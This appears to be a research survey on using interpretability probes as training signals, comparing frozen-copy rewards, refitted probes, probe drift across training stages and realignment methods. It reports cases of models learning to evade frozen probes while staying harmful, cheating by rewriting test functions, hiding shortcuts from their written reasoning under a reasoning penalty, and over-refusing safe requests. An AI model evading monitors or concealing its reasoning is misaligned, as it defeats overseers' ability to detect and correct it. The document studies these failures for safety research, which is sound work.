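Suppose a developer can't separate beliefs from desires inside a language model but still wants to base the reward on a probe's reading. The phone company might want this because checking every sales answer against a manual is slow, while running a probe takes almost no compute. Training on the reward can then change every weight, including those that produce the activations the probe reads. To keep the probe useful, researchers have tried either applying it to a copy of the model that training never changes, or applying it to the model in training and refitting it after every update.

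### A reader on a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, to invent fewer facts. Checking a claim about a historical figure takes a web search, which is too expensive to run on every answer in reinforcement learning. So they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a sample of Gemma's answers with web search, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. The questions came from a set of about 20,000 that ask for long, factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

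The training then works as follows:

1. A localisation probe finds the stretches of an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates whether each claim is false. Its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.94.
3. When this probe flags a claim, the model in training gets the claim back in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
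4. The researchers feed the response to the original, unchanged Gemma. One of two reward probes, for retractions or for corrections, reads the original's activations and estimates whether the response dealt with the error.
5. A policy gradient updates the model in training.

The main part of the reward for a response $y$ is a product,

$$R(y) = L(y)\, S(y)\, p\big(h_0(y)\big),$$

where $h_0(y)$ stands for the frozen model's activations on the response and $p$ is the reward probe's score. $L$ and $S$ are ratings that the frozen model writes out in words, for whether the response is legible and whether it is on topic. Because the terms multiply, gibberish that happens to get a high probe score still earns little. Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so a further term holds the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

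Computing the rewards for the first 300 of 360 training steps cost about \$3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about \$344,000.

#### What the 58% consists of

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, so that later sentences didn't build on an early mistake. The remaining 13 came from responses that resolved individual errors. The last two reductions require running the probes after training as well as during it, sampling 32 responses to each flagged claim, and using the reward probes to pick one.

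Much of the 35 points needed no reward training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary by the company where the researchers work, reports that inserting the untrained model's responses already gives a 24.9% reduction. The 10%, along with any improvement that training made to the responses, is therefore more relevant to what reward does to a model.

The 10% doesn't seem to come from saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and graded the results, so any consistent mistake in its judgments could raise both the reward and the final score. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

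#### Whether the probes still worked

After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used the scores to choose among the 32 responses. The chosen responses corrected and retracted essentially the same shares of errors as those chosen using the frozen copy. The researchers had thought these probes might get worse, since the training had optimised against them.

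This is encouraging, but the test used a single training run. Choosing the best response also requires only a correct ranking, so the test would not reveal a misplaced cutoff like the one Bottman and Oblomkov found in their bluffing models. The monitoring probes, whose scores never entered the reward, ran on the trained model at a fixed cutoff. Between 85% and 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% to 61% of the false claims. Here they also had to work on spans picked out by the localisation probe, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.94 from validation. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

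### What a frozen copy protects

A frozen copy of the model always gives the same reading for the same text, so a change in the trained model's activations can affect the reward only by changing what the model writes. Goodfire credits freezing with a different benefit, keeping gradients from flowing through the probe, but a policy gradient wouldn't send any through the probe anyway.

But training can still change what the model writes. If the frozen copy misjudges some kinds of text and they get more reward than they should, training will make them more common. The phone seller's remark that plenty of customers take the phone to the beach might be an example.

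The copy also interprets everything with the old model's knowledge. Suppose that training on support conversations teaches the phone seller that phones from a new factory leak. If it then tells a customer that one of these phones is waterproof, the frozen copy, which didn't get that training, may represent the sentence as true, and the probe will miss the lie. If the seller honestly says that the phone leaks, the probe may score the claim as false and lower the reward. This reward therefore pulls the model's statements towards what the old copy believed. The problem probably mattered little in the hallucination experiment, because facts about history didn't change during training, and the model was meant to correct errors when it already knew the right answer and retract the rest. It would matter more for a model that learns a lot about the world during reward training.

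*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares rewards of this kind with a loss that passes gradients through the probe, as ways to reduce harmful answers. When the probe was used only as a reward, its AUROC after training was 0.84–0.86, compared with 0.87 after training without a penalty for harm. The frozen-copy reward still rotated the representation by about 50 degrees in one model, Mistral, without making the original probe useless. The gradient loss was applied at layer 19, but original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards because the gradient passes back through all the earlier layers.

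Models trained with the frozen-copy reward refused 14–20% of the safe requests in XSTest, a test for excessive caution, compared with 2–10% for models trained with the probe loss. Refusals are probably among the easiest texts for the frozen copy to score as harmless. The phone seller could similarly avoid a deception penalty by declining to discuss water at all.

### A probe refitted as the model changes

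The refitting design takes the opposite approach. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the probes read the model in training, and gradients pass through them into its weights. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) \;+\; \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big).$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of an answer the model has just written, and $z_k$ is the score of probe $k$, which is positive if the token looks harmful or dishonest. A token with a score of 0.4 adds 1.4 to the sum, and a token adds nothing if every probe scores it at $-1$ or lower. The second term keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of the original model on ordinary, harmless instructions. Some runs used a single probe and others a set, such as 16 probes at the same layer, any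 of which could flag a token.

This calculation treats the sampled words as fixed data, so the probe term changes how the model represents what it has written without directly making any word more or less likely. Behaviour improves only if the layers that produce the next words use the changed representations, which the loss does not require.

The study compared three ways of handling the probes. In the frozen regime, the probes never change. In the continuously updated regime, the probes are trained further after each model update, on the same labelled examples but with the model's current activations. In the retrained regime, new probes trained from scratch replace the old ones. With frozen probes, the models learned to evade them and kept giving harmful answers after the probe loss had fallen to zero. Both other regimes reduced harmful answers substantially.

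The labelled examples explain why refitting helps. Consider a simple probe built from the average activation $\mu_1$ on dishonest examples and the average $\mu_0$ on honest ones:

$$z(h) = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\cdot\Big(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1 + \mu_0)\Big).$$

If training adds the same vector to every activation, refitting the probe moves both averages by that vector, and all the scores return to their old values. So a change that affects honest and dishonest text equally brings no lasting benefit. It can still lower the loss until the next refit, because each model update treats the probe as constant. A commenter under *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggested also passing gradients through the fitting of the probe, which would remove that temporary benefit. But training could then lower the scores of dishonest text by moving the two averages closer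 together, which would make dishonesty harder to read.

#### Effects on honesty and harmfulness

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B for 30 steps and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The original model's honesty score was 0.47. Training raised it to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. General abilities hardly changed. In one example, a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote it, but the trained model objected that the animal was real.

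Selecting the training checkpoint for analysis partly by its MASK score probably inflated the gains somewhat. With 100 prompts, one standard error is about 0.05. A rise of 0.28 is too large to attribute to chance and selection alone, but the ranking of the three kinds of probe is much less certain.

The harmfulness runs used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. Both became less harmful, though explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. A large share of the responses, particularly Mistral's, was disrupted text. Such text can satisfy the probe loss as well as a refusal does, because the loss doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. The ratings for legibility and relevance in Prasad and colleagues'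 reward guard against this outcome. In the honesty runs, the answers stayed coherent.

#### What the fresh probes can tell

The researchers fitted new linear probes to the continuously updated models to test whether training had made the models unreadable. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Model and property | Original model | After training against one probe | After training against 16 non-linear probes |
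|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These are good results for a method that sends gradients through a probe. However, the new probes were applied to fixed examples from a dataset, half of them harmful or dishonest. A model that can still understand a harmful text has to represent something about its content. The test shows that the trained model can still tell such texts from the others, but it is much weaker evidence that a probe could detect when the model itself is lying.

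On MASK, the data closest to lying under pressure, training lowered the probes' AUROC only slightly, from 0.73 for the original Qwen to 0.72 or 0.69. But the probes were weak from the start, so they had little performance to lose. In the bomb recipe example, a fresh probe gave the harmless recipe a low score overall but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* takes this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that partly responds to vocabulary would be expected to give the same result.

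### How the score enters training

The two designs differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) comes closer to isolating one difference. It uses toxicity probes on Gemma-3-1B in two kinds of training.

In the first, the original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the probe selected the least and most toxic. The model was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one response over another without a separate reward model. The probe had read only the original model, so it was in effect a frozen reader. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs. The test had 100 prompts, so the difference between 14% and 11% is three responses.

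The effect on readability was larger and in an unexpected direction. Refitted probes had an AUROC of 0.926 after training with one probe's choices but only 0.770 after training with the text classifier's choices. Training that never involved a probe can apparently make a model harder to read. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning the probe's preferences favors keeping the features the probe uses. They ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

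In the other kind of training, the model imitated toxic comments while the loss included the probe's score, with gradients passing through the probe. The probe term barely limited toxicity, which rose to 35% with it and 38% without it. The training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 for ordinary imitation, and refitting the probe brought it back to 0.973.

#### When the probe reads the model in training

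In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a setup where a probe reads the model being trained and the probe's score changes the reward. They consider this the most realistic setup for large training runs. Having the probe read a frozen copy instead requires developers to run a second model over every answer. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by rewriting the function that runs the tests, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

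Drift is the difference between the probe's scores, which run from 0 to 1, on the original model and the trained model when both are given the same text. When training penalised flagged answers, the score fell by an average of 0.24. A probe fitted on cheating from three earlier runs prevented nearly all cheating, but its scores still fell by 0.32 in new runs, so a reading can deteriorate even while behaviour looks good.

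This result appears to conflict with the argument that a scalar reward puts no direct pressure on activations. The known exceptions to that argument, such as large training steps and changes in the wording of answers, could explain the drift, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Prasad and colleagues saw no comparable damage to their rankings, but they tested only one run, on a task with an easy honest option.

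Drift disappeared when Wong and colleagues used the probe to screen answers, dropping flagged ones from training instead of penalising them. In the two-weight phone example, screening out the false claim would prevent the update that weakened the belief, although rewards for the remaining answers could still change it. Screening deters cheating less than a penalty does, and some models still learned to cheat. A penalty proportional to the probe's score, with twice the usual weight, made 40% of runs degenerate into wrong answers. Across all the probe experiments, larger penalties went with more drift, but the correlation was weak (0.24 in magnitude).

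| Source | What the probe read | Use of its score | Effect on readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen original | Reward | Same choice of responses on the trained model's activations |
| Wehner and Fritz, preferences | Original model | Choosing training pairs | Refitted AUROC 0.926, against 0.770 with a text classifier |
| Wehner and Fritz, imitation | Model in training | Loss with gradients | Old probe 0.942, refitted 0.973 |
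| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Model in training, with refitting | Loss with gradients | Refitted AUROC within 0.03 of the original |
| Wong and colleagues, penalty | Model in training | Lower reward | Score on the same text fell by 0.24 |
| Wong and colleagues, screening | Model in training | Dropping answers | No drift |

A developer who has to use a probe in training would be safer here with a frozen probe or screening. Refitting the probe makes a gradient loss more effective, and new probes worked afterwards, but the developer would have to keep labelled examples and fit new probes before trusting any reading.

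### The dispute over training on internals

Mowshowitz's rule against "the Most Forbidden Technique" excludes every design in the table. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its results as evidence against such an absolute rule. The results do count against the prediction that such training will quickly destroy a developer's ability to see what a model is doing, at least for models of up to 14 billion parameters and runs of at most 50 steps. But the researchers could confirm this only because they had labelled examples of harm and dishonesty. Mowshowitz is most concerned about misbehaviour that nobody has noticed, and developers have no labelled examples of that to refit a probe with.

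Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the monitoring study, defends research on such training but doesn't claim that developers should already use it on frontier models. Developers always train on some imperfect stand-in for what they want, such as human ratings of answers, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow behaviour as a stand-in but forbid internal activity. Training also tends to find the easiest solution, so fooling a probe only has to be harder than learning the desired behaviour.

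The hallucination result fits this argument well, since a model can always retract a claim it doubts. The phone seller has no similarly easy option, because the honest answer loses the sale. Results from tasks where honesty barely hurts performance are therefore weak evidence about tasks where it hurts a lot, which are the tasks where a company would most want a lie detector.

Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep refitting, because these may push a model towards representations that no simple probe can read. The refitting study found only faint signs of this. With probes retrained from scratch after every update, some later layers became harder to read, but the best layer stayed nearly as readable as before.

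The essay *training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* argues that the danger depends on how much a model can disguise a feature without damaging its own thinking, and on how strongly training pushes it to keep the misbehaviour. It argues that developers should explain why the features they read are more robust than the behaviour they want to remove, and predicts that almost none of them can.

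A belief that a model uses for many tasks may not be a robust feature. Its usefulness favors keeping the belief accurate, but not keeping it where the interpretability tool looks. Byrnes made this point in reply to a similar suggestion in the comments on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

#### What has to stay out of training

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that using interpretability in training could compromise it as an independent check. It proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute and can run constantly, while a test before deployment can use slower, more thorough ones. Goodfire admits that this plan is limited because its most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent things, and a model that violated the assumption could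 evade them all. The company sells a platform for shaping models with such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasts of AI progress, agrees that there is no strong principled reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on written reasoning. His condition is that developers keep at least one measure of what the model is really thinking, and never train on it or anything remotely similar. He considers written reasoning the best candidate for that measure. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which weakens the case for choosing it.

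Goodfire and Kokotajlo thus agree on keeping some tools out of training, but it is hard to decide which tools are too similar to the ones used in training to provide an independent check. Experiments give some reason to define similarity broadly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* found that a loss on one layer made probes less accurate at many others, so a held-out probe a few layers away is a poor check. Wong and colleagues found the same problem with language models used to judge answers. In three training runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34 points. Nanda lists as an open question whether training against a probe would also damage very different tools, such as those that translate activations into text. If it would, developers could not assume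 that switching tools gives them an independent test.

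## Keeping the separation through successive training stages

Even if a company keeps a probe out of one training run, it still has to use the probe on the resulting model and later on that model's successor. Suppose the phone company starts with a raw language model. It trains the model on example conversations, rewards it for sales, and then uses its answers to train a smaller, cheaper model (distillation). Finally, it adds the sales transcripts to a new model's training text. A stop-gradient can keep reward from changing beliefs within one training program, but it has no effect on the weights and text passed from one stage to the next.

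Traditionally, training starts with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns only from prediction. A copy saved at the end of this stage gives an auditor a clear reference point for what the model believed before any reward. Newer methods can remove that reference point.

### Rewards during pretraining

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, trained a model to reason in writing before predicting the next token of a mathematics text. Each prediction received a reward of 1 if it matched the text and 0 otherwise, and a policy gradient reinforced the reasoning that led to correct predictions. On the easiest of three test sets, the trained model predicted 45.1% of tokens correctly, compared with 41.6% for the original model's ordinary predictions. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole segments of text.

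Despite the method's name, the starting model wasn't free of reward. It was a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, a reasoning model trained with rewards. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, applied rewards to a raw model instead, as a last phase of pretraining. Their model writes a thought $c$ before the next token $x$, and the thought earns

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x \mid \text{context}, c) - \log \bar p(x \mid \text{context}),$$

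where $\bar p$ is the prediction, without a thought, of a slowly updated average of the model's own weights. Suppose a review continues "after ten minutes in the pool, the phone leaked". Without a thought, the model gives "leaked" a probability of 0.2. A thought that recalls the missing seal raises this to 0.6 and earns $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. A thought that the phone is waterproof lowers it to 0.05 and earns about $-1.39$.

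The method uses the same weights to generate thoughts and make predictions, and it has no ordinary prediction loss, so the policy gradient can reach every weight that holds a belief. But because the reward depends on what the text says, a false belief tends to lower the reward where the text is accurate, which isn't true of a reward for sales. Developers also have a reason to adopt the method, because it raised the average benchmark score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 30.3 to 36.0. After identical further training, the model scored 42.5, compared with 39.9 for one that had ordinary pretraining on the same tokens.

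The two rewards differ in how they treat uncertainty. Suppose 30% of reviews say that the phone leaked. A model that predicts "leaked" with probability $q$ and is rewarded only for exact matches expects

$$0.3q + 0.7(1-q) = 0.7 - 0.4q,$$

which is highest at $q = 0$. The reward favours always predicting that the phone stayed dry. A reward based on the logarithm of the probability is highest on average at $q = 0.3$, the true frequency. So a match-or-nothing reward can make a model's answers overconfident without any false text, although its activations might still encode the 30%.

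Reward can also influence pretraining through the choice of text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes mid-training, a stage in which the model trains on 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text to prepare it for reinforcement learning. It cites a finding that the same reward training worked well on a Qwen model and failed on a Llama model whose earlier data contained less reasoning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) recommends adding targeted data to the pretraining corpus when reward training doesn't work. If developers keep whichever corpus leads to the highest reward later, they are selecting the model's early beliefs partly by reward, before the model has received any.

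The same paper found that reward training already improved a model after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. A copy saved before reward training began could therefore have learned too little to serve as a record of the later model's beliefs. A developer who starts reward training this early could train a smaller comparison model on the same text using prediction alone.

### One loss for every stage

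Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, remove the boundaries between stages altogether. Pretraining and instruction tuning already use the same prediction loss. Song and colleagues show that suitable kinds of reward learning can use it too. The model samples several answers to a prompt, the trainer discards the failures, and the model learns to predict the successes. In symbols, the target is

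$$\pi^+(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x,\, r = 1),$$

the model's own distribution of answers, restricted to those that earned a reward. The trainer draws these answers and ordinary text from a shared buffer, in proportions that can change throughout training.

Suppose the phone seller makes the false claim in half of its answers, and 80% of false claims and 20% of honest answers lead to a sale. Out of 100 answers, 40 false ones and 10 honest ones succeed. The model then learns to predict text in which 80% of the answers are false. If it learns this perfectly, the odds of the false claim become 4 to 1, and another round raises them to 16 to 1.

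Every update in this example comes from a prediction loss, so the system would pass an audit that looked only for gradients from a reward. The auditor also has to check that reward played no part in selecting the text used to train the belief weights. Because the source of each example is known during training, engineers could keep reward-selected answers from updating the protected weights, as in gradient routing, but Song and colleagues don't try that. In their experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, mixing the sources gave better results on reasoning puzzles than training in separate stages with the same total compute, so the boundaries that an auditor relies on may reduce performance.

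### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning teaches a raw model to imitate example conversations. If the company picks the conversations that led to the most sales as examples, it applies the sales reward at this stage too. It can reduce the effect by choosing examples for accuracy and including honest answers that lost a sale. It should also record how it chose the examples, because no one can tell this from the examples alone.

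In the reinforcement stage, reward can act through all the routes described earlier, and an error in the training setup can add another. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run, not used for any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

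In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

These measurements cover the model's written reasoning, not its activations. The model may still have represented internally that it was taking shortcuts, and a probe might have detected this. But a similar mistake could feed a monitoring probe's score into the reward. To check for either mistake before a run, engineers can send the grader two records that differ only in the reasoning, or only in the probe's score, and confirm that both get the same reward.

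### Distillation from a reward-trained teacher

In the simplest kind of distillation, a student model learns to predict a teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Neither kind needs a reward. Yet suppose the company trained the teacher to earn a reward $R$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the original model $\pi_0$. The ideal result of that training is

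$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward for a false claim is 1 higher than for an honest answer and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the false claim relative to the honest answer are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as high as in the original model. A student that matches the teacher perfectly acquires the same preference. It may represent the claim as a sales technique or as a fact about the phone, and the loss alone doesn't determine which.

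*RL Starts before RL* (2026) recommends on-policy distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning. On text tasks, models prepared this way finished 7.28 points ahead of models that went straight to reinforcement learning. But if the teacher had reward training, that training has already influenced the student, even in a copy saved just before the student's own reward stage. The company could instead distil factual answers from a copy of the teacher saved before the sales reward, and use the later teacher only for skills such as arranging a delivery.

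### Text written for the next model

An earlier model can also influence a new model's beliefs from the start of pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) split documents into 128-token chunks. A finished model, typically from the previous round, rewrites the next chunk. It then scores the original, the rewrite and continuations written by the new model. In one version, the new model learns to predict the highest-scoring candidate.

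When Tan and colleagues continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model in this way, its factuality improved by 36.2% relative to ordinary pretraining. The judge of factuality treated the human continuation as the truth, which kept a connection to the original text. But the finished models used as judge and rewriter had their own preferences. One judge initially favoured continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the context, and without extra training, the rewriter would have refused to rewrite unsafe text. Tan and colleagues noticed and corrected both problems, but a preference that nobody noticed would have gone into the new model's training data.

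The share of recycled text makes a large difference. Suppose people's writing calls the phone waterproof 10% of the time, and each new model learns from a mixture of human text and its predecessor's sales answers. Let $m$ be the predecessor's share. If reward selection multiplies the odds of the claim by 4, as in the earlier sales example, the claim's frequency in the next mixture is

$$p_{\text{next}} = (1-m)\times 0.1 + m\,\frac{4p}{1+3p}.$$

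With $m = 0.5$, the frequency rises from 10% to 20%, 30% and 37% over three generations and levels off at about 42%. With $m = 0.1$, it levels off at about 13%. No gradient from any reward reaches the new models' pretraining.

A false claim can appear often in training data without the model coming to believe it. The model can learn that salespeople call the phone waterproof in sales transcripts and that repair records show leaks, just as it can predict an advertisement without treating it as accurate. Labels that identify each document's writer make this difference easier to learn, while having a model rewrite the repair records in the style of the sales transcripts makes it harder.

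A more serious objection to keeping beliefs and desires in separate stores is that many copies of an AI with aims its developers didn't intend might help to run the next system's training and write much of its data. The new system's belief store would then faithfully learn whatever the copies wrote. Checking the text for false statements might not be enough, because language models can pick up a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

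Byrnes intends the two-store design for an agent that learns mainly from its own experience. The objection is weaker for such an agent, because text can't change what happens when it drops a phone in water. However, even this agent would depend on others' accounts for most of history and for other people's private affairs, and its developers might train it in simulations that AIs had written. The design limits how a system's own rewards affect its beliefs, so developers would still need to control who supplies the evidence. They would need records of which model wrote, rewrote or selected each document, a body of text written and selected without models, and some facts that people had measured themselves, such as the results of water tests.

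### Moving a probe from one stage to the next

Each stage can also change activations enough to make an old probe unreliable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports surprisingly little damage. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the probes unchanged to two models from each base model's family, one distilled on DeepSeek-R1's answers and one instruction-tuned.

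The direction that separated the two kinds of request had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet on XSTest, whose harmless requests contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probes' AUROC changed by only $-0.011$ to $+0.027$. A 30-degree turn alone would leave about 87% of the separation, but the probes kept 88% to 98% of it on the distilled models. Perhaps some of the turning was in directions that didn't affect the probes' scores.

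The cutoff didn't transfer as well as the ranking. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of alarming but harmless requests as harmful in the raw models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Tsatsos also tested whether probes could detect harmful requests, not whether a model believed a claim. And the available reinforcement-learning versions of these models had barely changed from the originals, so testing them couldn't show whether a probe still works after reinforcement learning changes a model substantially.

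Two other studies found much more damage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued ordinary training. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on a 2-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model after routine updates. Fine-tuning with small adapters lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory caused a drop that large in fewer than 4%.

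Part of the disagreement comes from which property is probed. In Duan's tests, AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for personal-information probes, but in only 8% for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos also used XSTest and chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers. The distillation result may therefore not extend to a probe for whether the phone leaks.

#### Realigning an old probe

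Dingeto and Duan could both repair the damage without labelled examples. An auditor runs the same texts through the old model and the new one, which gives pairs of activations $h_i$ and $h'_i$. The auditor then finds the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert A h'_i + b - h_i \rVert^2.$$

This is an affine map, a combination of turning, stretching, skewing and shifting that makes the new activations resemble the old ones. The old probe, with direction $w$ and offset $c$, reads the result:

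$$w \cdot (A h' + b) + c = (A^\top w)\cdot h' + (w \cdot b + c).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary probe on the new model, with a new direction and a new offset. Realignment can therefore refit a probe without labelled texts.

With about 7,000 pairs, Dingeto restored the readings in all nine cases, including probes moved between models trained from different random starting points. Only rotating the activations recovered just about half of the loss. Duan's version repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the readings much worse, so the repair depended on comparing the same text in both models.

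#### What realignment can't repair

No map can restore information that the new model has lost. Dingeto caused such a loss by training models to make their activations resemble reconstructions of those activations. New probes failed on these models too.

A subtler problem arises when the model's belief has changed. Suppose one coordinate $t$ of the activations is $+1$ for a sentence that the model takes to be true and $-1$ for one it takes to be false. Another coordinate $s$ is 1 if the sentence is about the company's phone and 0 otherwise. The old model encoded "this phone is waterproof" as $t = -1$, and reward training has changed it to $t = +1$. If the fitting texts about the phone are all claims of this kind, the map

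$$t_{\text{old}} = t_{\text{new}} - 2s$$

reproduces the old activations exactly. The realigned probe then classifies the sentence as false, although the new model takes it to be true. The map has treated the changed belief as drift and cancelled it.

An auditor can reduce this risk by fitting the map only on texts about subjects that the reward doesn't affect, such as cities or kitchen appliances, and then applying the probe to sentences about the phone. The map may work less well on those sentences, so the auditor also needs some labelled sentences about phones. Neither Dingeto nor Duan trained a model towards a false belief, so their results don't show how well realignment would distinguish drift from a change in belief.

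#### Training a model to stay readable

Dingeto also tried to prevent the loss of readable information. During training, small added classifiers predicted chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors were used to update the model as well. The correct answers came from the words in the text, not from the model, so training couldn't reduce those errors just by making the model consistent with itself. In a 160-million-parameter model, new probes could then read the chosen words with an AUROC of up to 0.99, compared with about 0.78 without the method. The method made the model's predictions only slightly worse.

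The benefit faded quickly once training continued without the classifiers. In a test of identifying which of 64 words had appeared, accuracy fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps and to 17% within 2,000. Applying the classifiers at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%. A developer who wants this protection would therefore have to keep applying the classifiers through instruction tuning, reward training and distillation.

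Even then, readable information may not be a belief. When Dingeto changed the relevant activations, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so those activations would fail the use criterion. A company could end up with a phone seller that keeps an accurate, easily read record of the leak but relies on something else when it answers.

### Systems that keep learning during use

A system that learns from prediction and reward together while people use it never finishes training. A Dreamer-type agent can keep improving its world model and its policy at the same time, and Song and colleagues' trainer can keep mixing new rewarded answers with ordinary text. The company therefore has no obvious moment to save a copy or check a probe.

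Learning to predict before learning from reward may still help. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), agents that learned to model their environment or reflect on their own actions before reward training consistently ended with better results than agents that had only imitated examples. But this finding concerns the beginning of an agent's training, and reward can influence everything the agent observes afterwards.

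The company also can't assume that occasional rounds of pure prediction training will correct the beliefs without side effects. When Dong and colleagues gave their original model ordinary next-token training on the mathematics text, its score on reasoning problems fell from 51.2 to 10.7. Keeping some prediction data in the mixture throughout is probably safer than large corrective rounds, provided that reward wasn't used to select that data.

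The company can create its own hand-overs by pausing training after a set number of updates. It has to measure drift in its own system to find the right interval, but how quickly Dingeto's small models changed suggests starting with a few hundred updates. The company should map each new snapshot directly to one reference copy. If it instead mapped each snapshot to the previous one, and every map kept 98% of the separation, only about 55% would remain after 30 maps.

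The reference copy will eventually go out of date, because it has no beliefs about phones released after the company saved it. The company can then adopt a newer copy, but it should first test that copy on facts established without the system's help. Otherwise, any false belief the system acquired in the meantime becomes part of the new reference.

### A schedule for each hand-over

The company needs two fixed collections before training begins. One contains unlabelled reference texts on subjects the reward doesn't affect, for realigning probes. The other contains labelled questions on which the true answer and the rewarded answer differ.

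| Hand-over | Freeze | Save | Refit | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining to instruction tuning | The last copy that received no reward | Its activations on both collections | Realign probes after tuning and reset their cutoffs | Any rewards in pretraining, and how developers chose the text |
| Instruction tuning to reward training | The tuned model, for use with frozen readers | Its answers to the labelled questions | Fit probes on those questions | Everything the grader receives, and which losses update which weights |
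| Reward training to distillation | The teacher and its pre-reward copy | Rejected answers as well as rewarded ones | Realign probes to the student, then check them on labelled questions | Which teacher wrote each answer, and which rewards it had received |
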